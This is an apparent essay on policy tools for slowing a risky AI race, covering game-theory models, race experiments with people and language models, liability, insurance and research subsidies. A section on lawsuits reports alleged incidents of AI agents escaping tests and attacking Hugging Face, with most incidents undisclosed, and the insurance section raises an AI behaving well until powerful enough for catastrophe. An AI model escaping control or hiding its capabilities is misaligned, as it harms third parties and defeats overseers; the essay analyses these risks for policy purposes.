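Gan finds that when one laboratory holds back slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the value of each company, but speed up if it is small. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. In both models, a pledge that nobody believes achieves little.

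If a rule binds every developer and delays them all by the same amount, each laboratory keeps the same chance of finishing first. A founder who only wants to win waits longer but keeps their place, so it hardly matters whether the prize is money or prestige. A laboratory that chooses to slow down alone gives up part of its chance at both.

If the laboratories would accept a delay of no more than 12 months, the best common limit in Gan's model is 7.7%, which is far less drastic than 0.06% and lowers the risk to 47%. But under any common limit, a laboratory that secretly sped up would still improve its odds of winning, so the others would need some way to check.

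The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not a common rule in this sense, because it is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure those controls work, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

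In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. It could make the race safer, though. If audits led every laboratory to raise its spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

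Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but leave each company free to choose its own pace. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work. The audits might also affect companies' reputations, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, which limits how much a bad result could embarrass a company.

Complete openness also slows Gan's laboratories to the common-rule pace. If each laboratory published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a commercial reason to hurry. Openness would work less well on founders who want prestige, because the first to publish a breakthrough would still get the credit.

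### Penalties paid in speed

Time is highly valuable in a race, so a penalty might work better if it delays a developer instead of fining it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe teams move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains. Teams copy whichever strategy has the highest payoff.

Suppose teams that take risks move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the race is short, so the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way. If two rivals both take risks, they reach the prize sooner, but each keeps its share only if it avoids a setback. Both would do better being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a team that takes risks against a safe rival gets the whole prize, so teams end up safe only if the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they take risks that leave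 them all worse off.

The 78% figure assumes that a team loses the entire prize if it has a setback. Suppose a quarter of the prize is credit for being first, which a team keeps even after a setback. Then even if a setback were certain, the team would lose only 75% of the prize, so safe development would never become the norm. A fine that took all of an unsafe winner's money would fail for the same reason, so a penalty has to put the credit at risk too.

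Smaller fines do even less in a short race. In one version of the model, teams caught developing unsafely in any round lose that round's earnings. The final prize is worth 100 per round on average and market earnings are only 4 per round, so losing a round's earnings barely matters. In a long race, where most of the money comes from sales along the way, Han and colleagues find that this penalty does discourage unsafe development.

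The follow-up *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the team that does it. Safe teams can instead reward each other with knowledge or staff, which speeds up the recipient and slows the giver.

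When the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, punishment reduces unsafe development, even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver, and they usually help less than punishment. When that chance is below 33%, effective punishment does harm by discouraging risks that would have left the teams better off. Rewards don't have this drawback, so Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when there is good reason to think the danger is high.

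That advice is too permissive about low risks in AI, because the model includes only the developers' gains and losses, and a risk worth taking for two laboratories may not be worth it for everyone else. The point about speed is more useful. Making a careless developer wait three months puts both its profit and its recognition at risk, while a fine affects only its profit. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 shows that governments can already impose delays.

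### What people did in an experimental race

Most of this is theory, and people may not behave as it predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simple race on 340 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

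The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk and kept the small sums they had earned along the way.

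The main planned comparison was between the 60% and 90% groups, which did not differ significantly. From the second round on, people in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time.

This is surprising, because the higher risk changes which strategies make sense. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose unsafe development tie with 68 points each. Each keeps 27 points on average if the maximum risk is 60%, but only 7 if it is 90%. A player who deliberately lost by making one safe choice would keep 16.6 points for certain, so losing on purpose makes sense only in the 90% group.

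One possible explanation is that the penalty rises gradually with each unsafe choice, while the prize depends only on being ahead. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. If both players reason this way, they can push each other into making many unsafe choices, one at a time. A real fine for each skipped test could have the same weakness.

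People may still respond to penalties when the starting point is low. Participants in the group with a 10% maximum risk chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more than those in the other two groups. This evidence is weaker because the researchers added that group later and recruited it from a different mix of countries. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum risk. The effect of the maximum risk isn't significant in the analyses that adjust for nationality and other differences.

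The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. If real developers copy each other in this way, a penalty that made one more careful would also make its rival more careful, so the race would amplify the penalty's effect. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't prove that the rival's move caused the response. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people act less safely is even weaker. That effect is only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

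We can learn little about prestige from the experiment, because players were anonymous and the prize was £2. Some may have valued winning for its own sake, which would help explain why the higher risk didn't deter them, but nobody measured this. The penalty was also unlike most real ones, because a court can hold a developer liable for an accident whether or not it was winning, and a catastrophe could hurt the losers and everyone else.

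### The same race with language models

In August 2026, a team that included both of these researchers published a version of the game with language models in place of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' choices with those of the human players and with a theoretical prediction.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk of 10% | Maximum risk of 60% | Maximum risk of 90% |
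|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models chose unsafe development less often as the penalty rose, though the change was much less sharp than the theory predicts. The two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sudden switch the theory predicts, choosing unsafe development almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano's rates look most like people's, but it didn't respond to its rival's last move the way people did.

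Each figure for a model comes from only 20 players in ten races, and it isn't clear that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17% of the time.

They also described the company's executive in the instructions. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk measured before the race had almost no relation to how they played. Telling a language model that it is a glory-seeking founder would therefore be a poor way to find out how a real founder responds to a fine.

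## Does liability change the conduct of people for whom money is secondary?

A penalty can only slow a race if the developer expects it to hurt. The threat of damages may have little effect on the person who decides how long to test a model. The damages may be more than the company can pay, or the harm so great that nobody survives to sue. The developer may be sure that no harm will happen. Or the company may pay while the person who made the decision loses almost nothing.

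### Harm too large to pay for

A judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has less reason to be careful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and $60 million of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. Testing lowers the expected harm by $100 million, so it is worth doing. Because a developer with $50 billion would pay for the whole disaster, testing saves it $100 million in expected damages, so it tests. A developer with $5 billion can lose only that much, so testing saves it $25 million, less than the tests cost, and it doesn't test.

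Caring about things other than money can reduce this problem. Suppose one founder owns the whole $5 billion company and values running it as much as another $10 billion. In bankruptcy, the founder would lose the equivalent of $15 billion. Testing would be worth $75 million to the founder, who would pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) criticizes the standard theory of judgment-proofness for leaving out such losses and the future profits a bankrupt company would miss.

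Trout asks whether frontier AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurance any company can buy. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, but writes that the company didn't fund the research. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid the $20 billion, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Most AI startups would have gone bankrupt. Musk's fortune made xAI less likely to go bankrupt than the others, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to ask investors for more money just when those investors might have wanted to leave.

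Anthropic now passes the test comfortably. When Trout wrote, it had annualized revenue of about $2 billion and investors valued it at about $60 billion. By November 2026 its cash and the expected proceeds of its share sale came to about $248 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would take about 8% of that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Mowshowitz explains came from Anthropic's rising share price. The rise forced the company to revalue notes that investors have since effectively converted into shares, so the loss does not suggest that it is close to failure.

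xAI now has SpaceX's $75 billion share sale behind it. OpenAI's position is less clear, although Brockman's stake alone is worth more than the $20 billion in Trout's test. A court can't normally take a shareholder's property to pay the company's debts, and shares in an AI company would probably lose much of their value after an AI disaster.

A company that passes this test may still be unable to pay for the worst disasters. Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million for each life, the damages would be $10 trillion. A company that could raise $1 trillion would run out of money after the first 100,000 deaths, and liability would give it no financial reason to prevent the other 900,000. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue, and Weil points out that a smaller catastrophe could also stop the courts from working.

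Trout came to think that judgment-proofness isn't the industry's main problem, though he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He asks readers to imagine a law that made OpenAI and xAI hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. His gut feeling is that Altman and Musk wouldn't act much differently, because competition and overconfidence influence them more.

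This is a guess about two people, and it may underestimate the law's effect on budgets. OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Unless investors had provided the $80 billion separately, setting it aside would have left far less for computing power. The law could therefore have slowed Altman down even if he never thought about being sued.

### Developers who don't expect the harm

Suppose a model would do $10 billion of harm if it went wrong. The regulator puts the chance of this at 1%, so the expected harm is $100 million by its estimate. The developer puts the chance at 0.1%, so it estimates its expected damages at $10 million. If the release is worth $50 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer goes ahead under full strict liability, although the regulator thinks it shouldn't.

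The regulator could correct for this by multiplying damages by ten, but that would also deter some releases that should go ahead. Suppose another developer has an equally dangerous model, agrees that the risk is 1%, and would gain $500 million by releasing it. With damages ten times as high, this developer expects to pay $1 billion, so it cancels the release.

The regulator would need to know what each developer believes to set the right multiple for it. Asking wouldn't help, because developers would get a lower multiple by claiming to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore conclude that charges based on harm generally fail when developers' beliefs differ from society's and the regulator can't observe them.

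Collecting the money in advance solves part of the problem. A tax of $100 million on the release would stop the optimistic developer in the example, whatever it believed. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer can also try out an algorithm on a limited number of people, who may suffer if it is harmful. In a 2025 version of the paper, they find that a tax set in advance can produce the right decisions about full release but may cause too much experimentation beforehand. An optimistic developer expects a trial to reassure the regulator and lower the tax, so it overvalues the trial. They recommend that a regulator instead approve releases in two stages, which amounts to licensing.

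Guerreiro and colleagues note that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, disagree about the threat from AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about it, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismiss such fears as overblown.

The developers who most need to be restrained by liability may also be the most optimistic about the danger. Trout compares the race to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. In the AI race, the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies can quickly correct their mistakes about common accidents, but they get few chances to learn about rare disasters. Trout adds that technology startup founders tend to be unusually confident and willing to take risks. If so, the threat of damages will deter the leading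 developers least, even those whose founders care a great deal about money.

### Why good intentions aren't enough

Trout also describes a founder who doesn't mind losing money and wants to give humanity its greatest invention since fire. The founder thinks they have made a superhuman AI safe, ignores warnings from the few outsiders who know about the project, and releases it.

Such founders are dangerous partly because there may be several of them. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a release would be disastrous, and each developer means well but independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance of disaster is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

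Liability does little when a founder underestimates the expected harm, because damages don't correct that mistake. In the example with the $10 billion harm, a founder who cared about strangers as much as about the company would already count the expected harm as a cost, but would estimate it at only $10 million. Liability would add another $10 million. The $20 million total is still less than the $50 million the release is worth, so the founder would go ahead.

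A careful founder could treat other developers' caution as evidence. If four rivals had built the same system and all had decided against releasing it, the fifth developer should suspect that it had missed something. But in a race, a founder can't easily tell whether rivals are holding back or are just behind, and a founder who wants to be first has a reason to prefer to think they are behind.

### When the company pays and the founder doesn't

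Even if a company expects to pay damages, the people in charge may lose little of their own money. Anthropic's founders, for example, would bear only about 2% of any damages after making their planned gifts.

People for whom money is secondary might still care about their company's money because it pays for computing power. But at a rich company, even a large payout is a small part of the budget. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class-action copyright case, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. That is about 1% of the cash Anthropic had in October 2026.

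Some American states have therefore sued executives as well as companies. In June 2026 Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally over the risks of ChatGPT. The state claims negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things, and wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses Altman and the company of ignoring safety warnings. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants.

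Personal liability closes the gap between the company's loss and the founder's only if the founder personally pays. Companies commonly cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them. Trout cites Baker and Griffith's finding that the insurers of directors and officers often do little to prevent misconduct. The founders of the leading companies are also extremely rich. A $100 million judgment would take about 0.3% of Brockman's stake in OpenAI.

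But a lawsuit can hurt someone in other ways. Musk's case against OpenAI made Brockman's private journal public even though the case failed. A founder who cares about reputation might fear that kind of exposure more than damages. The best evidence on whether lawsuits influence people who don't pay the damages is about doctors.

### What doctors do when somebody else pays

Most American doctors have malpractice insurance, so they rarely pay damages themselves. If they cared only about damages, the threat of a lawsuit should hardly affect how they treat patients.

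Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber tested this in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) using an exception in American military law. During the period they studied, people on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families could sue over their own care there. Anyone could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

Soldiers differ from their families as patients, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at what happened when the military closed a hospital on a base. Soldiers who then went to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, which their families already had. The change in the families' treatment shows the effect of switching hospitals, and any additional change in the soldiers' treatment should come from their new right to sue.

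Frakes and Gruber estimate that when patients can't sue, spending on hospital care is about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to the patients. They call this evidence suggestive.

Fear of paying damages is an unlikely explanation. When a soldier's husband or wife sues over treatment in a military hospital, the federal government is the defendant and pays any damages. The doctor owes nothing and has no insurance premium that could rise. Everyone could sue in civilian hospitals, so the comparison depends on the difference inside military hospitals between patients who could sue the government and patients who couldn't.

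This doesn't prove that doctors were avoiding stigma. After a payment, the military may report the doctor to a national database that hospitals check before hiring, so a lawsuit can reduce a doctor's future income. A lawsuit also takes time and is unpleasant, even for someone who doesn't care what colleagues think. There is some evidence against the financial explanation, though. In *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits Are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (2010), Carrier and colleagues compared states with and without common limits on malpractice suits and found only modest differences in how much doctors worried about being sued.

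If disgrace influences people, it could change the decision of the founder who would pay $30 million to stay first. Under strict liability, skipping the tests was still $23 million cheaper for this founder than running them. The tests cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.5%, so the founder would run them if avoiding public blame for a disaster were worth more than about $1.5 billion to them. Someone with tens of billions of dollars who wants future generations to admire them might well pay that much.

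It is harder for liability to change conduct at AI companies than at hospitals. A doctor gives up little by ordering an extra scan, which may even earn the hospital money, but a founder who spends three more months on testing could lose first place. A patient also usually knows which doctor to blame, whereas hundreds of people work on an AI model, and many of them could reasonably say that someone else made the decision.

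The results for patients are another reason for caution. If spending 5% less did them no measurable harm, the care that doctors added out of fear of lawsuits probably did them little good. An AI company that fears lawsuits might likewise run tests that would look good in court but uncover nothing useful.

### What courts are being asked to do

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, during tests of their hacking ability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's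 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and had told the public about only 27.

California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its law on unfair competition. The total could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each entity, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If each entity committed one violation for each of a million misled users, OpenAI would owe $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but it may be hard to show that testing an unreleased model earned any.

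The lawsuit's most important demand may be for a court order that makes OpenAI change its practices. If the order stopped some experiments until OpenAI had a safer place to run them, the company would lose time and ground to rivals that no court had restrained, which would matter to a founder who wants to win. An OpenAI spokesperson complained that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

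It is too early to know whether the lawsuit will make OpenAI more careful. OpenAI had already said in August that it was isolating its tests better, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. California announced its investigation in September. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to these changes, but so may embarrassment or OpenAI's wish to keep control of its systems.

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a suit that goes much further than the state's. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

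Such an order would apply the same rule to all five companies, but developers outside the lawsuit could still catch up. The court may also be reluctant to stop an entire industry because of disasters that haven't happened.

These two cases don't show that the plaintiffs have given up on financial incentives. California's unfair competition law lets a court issue orders, impose penalties and make a company return money, but it doesn't provide for ordinary damages. Florida, which also relies on other laws, asked for damages.

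### Punitive damages for near misses

The attack on Hugging Face resembles what Weil calls a near miss. The intruders got into five customer datasets, which might lead to modest damages, but agents that escape a test and break into another company could do much worse next time. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that such an incident shows to be possible. The developer would then pay for the danger before a catastrophe that could leave no court to collect the money.

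Whether punitive damages for near misses work depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion at a time. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and the developer pays $20 billion for each, it faces the equivalent of $20 trillion in damages for the catastrophe. If there are only ten, it faces $200 billion, which is far too little to reflect the deaths of a million people. Weil accepts that punitive damages won't deter the most extreme risks if near misses are rare, and suggests that governments might then need to approve models in advance.

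An optimistic founder will probably take a penalty for near misses more seriously than a larger penalty for a catastrophe. The founder may be certain that AI will never kill a million people, but it is much harder to be certain that agents will never escape from a test after they have done so dozens of times.

Large penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. If California is right, OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public even without the threat of a $20 billion judgment for each. Weil's rule would need inspectors or employees who report what happens inside the company. It would also need courts to estimate how bad an incident could have been, and Weil says researchers still have to develop methods for this.

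California isn't asking for punitive damages of this kind, so the case won't test the idea directly.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make people more careful even though someone else pays for the harm they cause, because an insurer that expects to pay has reasons to watch its customers, charge reckless ones more, and refuse to cover the worst. In a study of American drivers that Trout cites, people who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. However, these drivers had volunteered and were safer than average to begin with.

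For AI, the most useful feature of insurance is that the insurer's estimate of the risk replaces the developer's. Suppose a law requires a developer to have $2 billion of cover. A developer that puts the risk of a claim for the full amount at 0.1% a year thinks a year's cover is worth $2 million. An insurer that puts the risk at 1% will charge at least $20 million, and the developer has to pay that even if it disagrees with the estimate. The developer also needs an insurer that doesn't share its enthusiasm to agree to cover it, which helps against the unilateralist's curse. The law has to make the insurance compulsory because, as Trout points out, overconfident people tend to buy too little.

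The premium alone wouldn't change a developer's conduct much. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which Anthropic could pay for more than 600 years from the cash it held in October. An insurer would have more influence through its power to set conditions or refuse cover, since Weil's rule would stop a developer from deploying a model unless it had cover or enough capital of its own.

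Trout thinks that whether insurance makes AI safer would depend on the details of the law. A law that required about $100 million of cover for many kinds of accident would do little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and put little effort into preventing them. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to have at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Trout would also ban captives, which are insurers that a firm owns and uses to insure only itself, because a company such as Google could otherwise satisfy the law by buying insurance from its own subsidiary.

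Ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell such a policy, and Trout expects the market to fail above roughly $500 million. The developers could instead set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could force insurance companies to provide cover jointly. Trout prefers the mutual because its members would profit from preventing accidents and could vote on how it treats each of them. American nuclear operators have such a mutual and also press each other to be careful.

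Trout's employer could benefit from a law that creates more demand for AI insurance, but his proposal doesn't simply promote what the company sells. He sees little reason to require insurance against small and medium-sized accidents, the kind AI insurance startups currently cover.

A more serious problem is that a mutual insurer would belong to the same optimistic companies whose judgment it is supposed to correct. Its members might also set low standards so that none of them fell behind competitors outside the mutual. An insurer from outside the industry would have less reason to share the companies' optimism and would gain nothing from being first.

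Any insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid blame rather than accidents. Trout cites research on cybersecurity by Schwarcz and Wolff, who found that insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information about their customers. Strict liability leaves less room for this, because a company can't escape paying by showing that it was careful.

Insurance also can't remove the ceiling on what a developer pays. An insurer with $2 billion at stake loses the same amount whether a disaster does $2 billion of harm or $10 trillion. Trout argues that the precautions that prevent moderately large disasters should also prevent some of the largest. That is plausible if a laboratory keeps losing control of its agents, but less so if an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because an insurer would have no smaller accidents to learn from.

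## Can taxes and subsidies redirect researchers towards safety?

Liability and insurance can make carelessness expensive, but someone still has to discover which precautions work. To encourage this research, a government could offer researchers tax breaks, grants or prizes, or tax research it wants less of. Taxes do affect how much inventors invent and where they live. But AI safety depends more on what researchers study, and that seems expensive to change.

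### Whether and where people invent

In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) tested whether inventors in general ignore money, as people tend to picture great inventors such as Edwin Land of Polaroid doing. They tracked everyone who had patented something in the United States since 1920 and matched them to the taxes they faced.

A state may change its taxes when its economy changes, so simply comparing high-tax and low-tax states would be misleading. Akcigit and colleagues instead compared inventors in different tax brackets in the same state and year. They also isolated the part of each tax change that came from the federal government, which is unlikely to react to one state's economy, and looked at what happened after sharp tax changes. All three methods gave consistent results.

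The results are elasticities with respect to the share of income that people keep after tax. If the tax rate falls from 40% to 34%, an inventor keeps 66 cents of each dollar instead of 60, which is 10% more. An elasticity of 0.8 means that the inventor produces about 8% more patents.

Akcigit and colleagues found roughly that for personal income tax. For corporate tax, the elasticity was about 0.5 for company inventors, while independent inventors produced as many patents as before. The average quality of patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, hardly changed.

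So inventors as a group respond to money, but we can't tell from this evidence what motivates them. Someone who loves inventing may still produce less if a tax leaves them with less money for materials. Companies also make some of the decisions, so a tax on an AI company's profits could slow its research even if every researcher there worked purely out of curiosity.

Taxes also influence where inventors live, especially those who come from somewhere else:

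| Inventors living in a state | Elasticity for personal income tax | Elasticity for corporate tax |
|---|---|---|
| From that state | 0.10–0.15 | 0.4 |
| From other states | 1.0–1.5 | 2.9 |
| Average | 0.34 | 1.0 |

The best inventors may be the most mobile. Akcigit and colleagues cite Moretti and Wilson, who found that star scientists' moves between American states had an elasticity of 1.8 with respect to personal taxes on the top 5% of inventors. An earlier study by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva found that the number of star inventors in a country had a tax elasticity of about 1 for foreigners, but only 0.03 for those born there. A country that taxed its AI researchers heavily would therefore lose mainly foreigners.

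When a researcher moves, one place gains what another loses. Akcigit and colleagues attribute most of the effect of state corporate taxes to such moves. Wilson, quoted in NBER's lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, found that state research incentives also mostly shift research from one state to another. A state that offered generous subsidies for AI safety might likewise draw researchers away from neighboring states, and a state that taxed risky research might only send it elsewhere.

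None of this shows whether taxes influence who becomes an inventor, because patent records include only people who have already invented something. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question with a model based on the careers and tax returns of 1.2 million American inventors. The model predicts that cutting top tax rates would do little to increase innovation.

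Bell and colleagues predict that taxes have little effect on whether people become inventors, but stress that they have no direct evidence for this. People who never encounter inventing as a possible career won't consider it, whatever it pays. The inventors who matter most already earn so much that a small change in tax wouldn't alter their choice of career. Those with the most-cited 1% of patents average more than $1 million a year in their forties. If young people can't tell whether they will be that successful, even a high top tax rate won't deter many of them, because they would pay it only if they became rich.

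The evidence about exposure is better. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors. They also tended to invent the same kinds of things as the people around them, and girls were influenced by local women who invented but not by local men. Early exposure therefore seems to affect what people work on as well as whether they become inventors. If AI is similar, internships and mentors in safety research might do more than a tax break for people who already have careers.

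### The price of changing a scientist's subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get an established scientist to change subject, using evidence from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In the NIH's ordinary grant competitions, scientists propose whatever they want to study. The NIH also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for particular subjects, such as new tools for studying the microbes in the human body.

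If scientists could change subject effortlessly, they would enter whichever funding competitions offered the best prospects until all were equally attractive. If a generous call for proposals attracts only people who already work on something similar, the others must find it hard to switch, and the extra money needed to attract them measures how hard they find it.

Myers measured how far each scientist would have to move by using an algorithm to compare the text of each request with the scientist's earlier publications. The algorithm gave more weight to shared subjects that were rare. Myers then looked at which of more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request led to an application. Only about 1 in 1,800 did.

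A larger fund also attracts more rivals, which makes it less appealing. Myers estimated how many competitors each scientist would have expected and adjusted for this. In one version of the analysis, the adjustment raised the estimated appeal of money by about 70%. Even then, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money.

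Myers found that it took a fourfold increase in funds to persuade a scientist to move one standard deviation away from their past work. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the amount as an extra $1 million a year.

A standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a vaccine for dengue, a related disease, on the same kind of monkey. A project one standard deviation further away would be to test a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, still on rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would need four times the funding to choose that project over the dengue vaccine.

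Familiarity also matters mainly for researchers whose work closely matches a request. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a request affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

The fourfold figure doesn't measure how much scientists love their subjects, because the money pays for research and isn't a personal reward. Some of it may have to cover time spent learning a new field and equipment, a single piece of which can cost more than $100,000. Even a scientist eager to switch would have those expenses.

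The NIH's choice of subjects may also distort the estimate. Its staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps in research, so scientists may already have disliked some of the subjects. That would make switching look more expensive than it usually is. But Congress also influences the choice, and it may favor subjects that scientists find promising, which would have the opposite effect.

### Paying people to switch or funding the enthusiasts

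Suppose a government has $12 million a year for AI safety research and a typical project costs $300,000. It could fund 40 researchers who already want to do this work. If it had to offer four times as much to attract people from a nearby subject, it could fund only ten. If they were two standard deviations away and each step required another fourfold increase, it could fund two. (Myers doesn't estimate the cost of such a large move.)

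The extra money would do some good, since it would give the two researchers much larger research budgets. But if the first $300,000 produces most of a safety project's benefits, funding enthusiasts is far better value.

The difference might be smaller in AI than in medicine. Capability and safety researchers often use the same computers and much of the same software, so switching may not require new equipment. How much they must learn also varies. Someone who trains models to follow instructions may need to learn little before training them to refuse dangerous ones, while someone who moves from chip efficiency to the theory of how models deceive people could have to start again.

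However, the government will eventually run out of enthusiasts to fund. If only 15 suitable people want to do safety research, it can fund all of them for $4.5 million and have $7.5 million left. It could use the remainder to pay established researchers to switch, or to help students discover the subject before they have spent years on something else. Bell and colleagues' findings favor helping students, but training them takes time, and AI companies may build dangerous systems before they finish.

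Attracting a capability researcher may also help by slowing the work they leave behind, if their old employer can't easily replace them. If fewer than 100 people can lead the most important research, as Nottingham believes, hiring one of them could matter much more than hiring one of thousands of engineers. But other laboratories will also pay the most to keep these leaders, who may already be working on exactly what interests them.

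The form of a subsidy may matter as much as its size. A curious researcher who already has a good salary might prefer a large allocation of computing power to a bonus.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Subsidizing computers for AI developers is riskier than subsidizing them for individual researchers, because developers can use them to race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning. More safety reduces the chance of a disaster, which costs every developer money and wipes out the winner's prize.

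A developer that spends *Xₚ* units of computing power on performance achieves a level of

*p = BXₚᵝ*,

where *B* is its productivity and *β* measures how quickly performance grows with computing power. If it spends *Xₛ* units on safety, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

*s = AXₛᵅp⁻ᶿ*,

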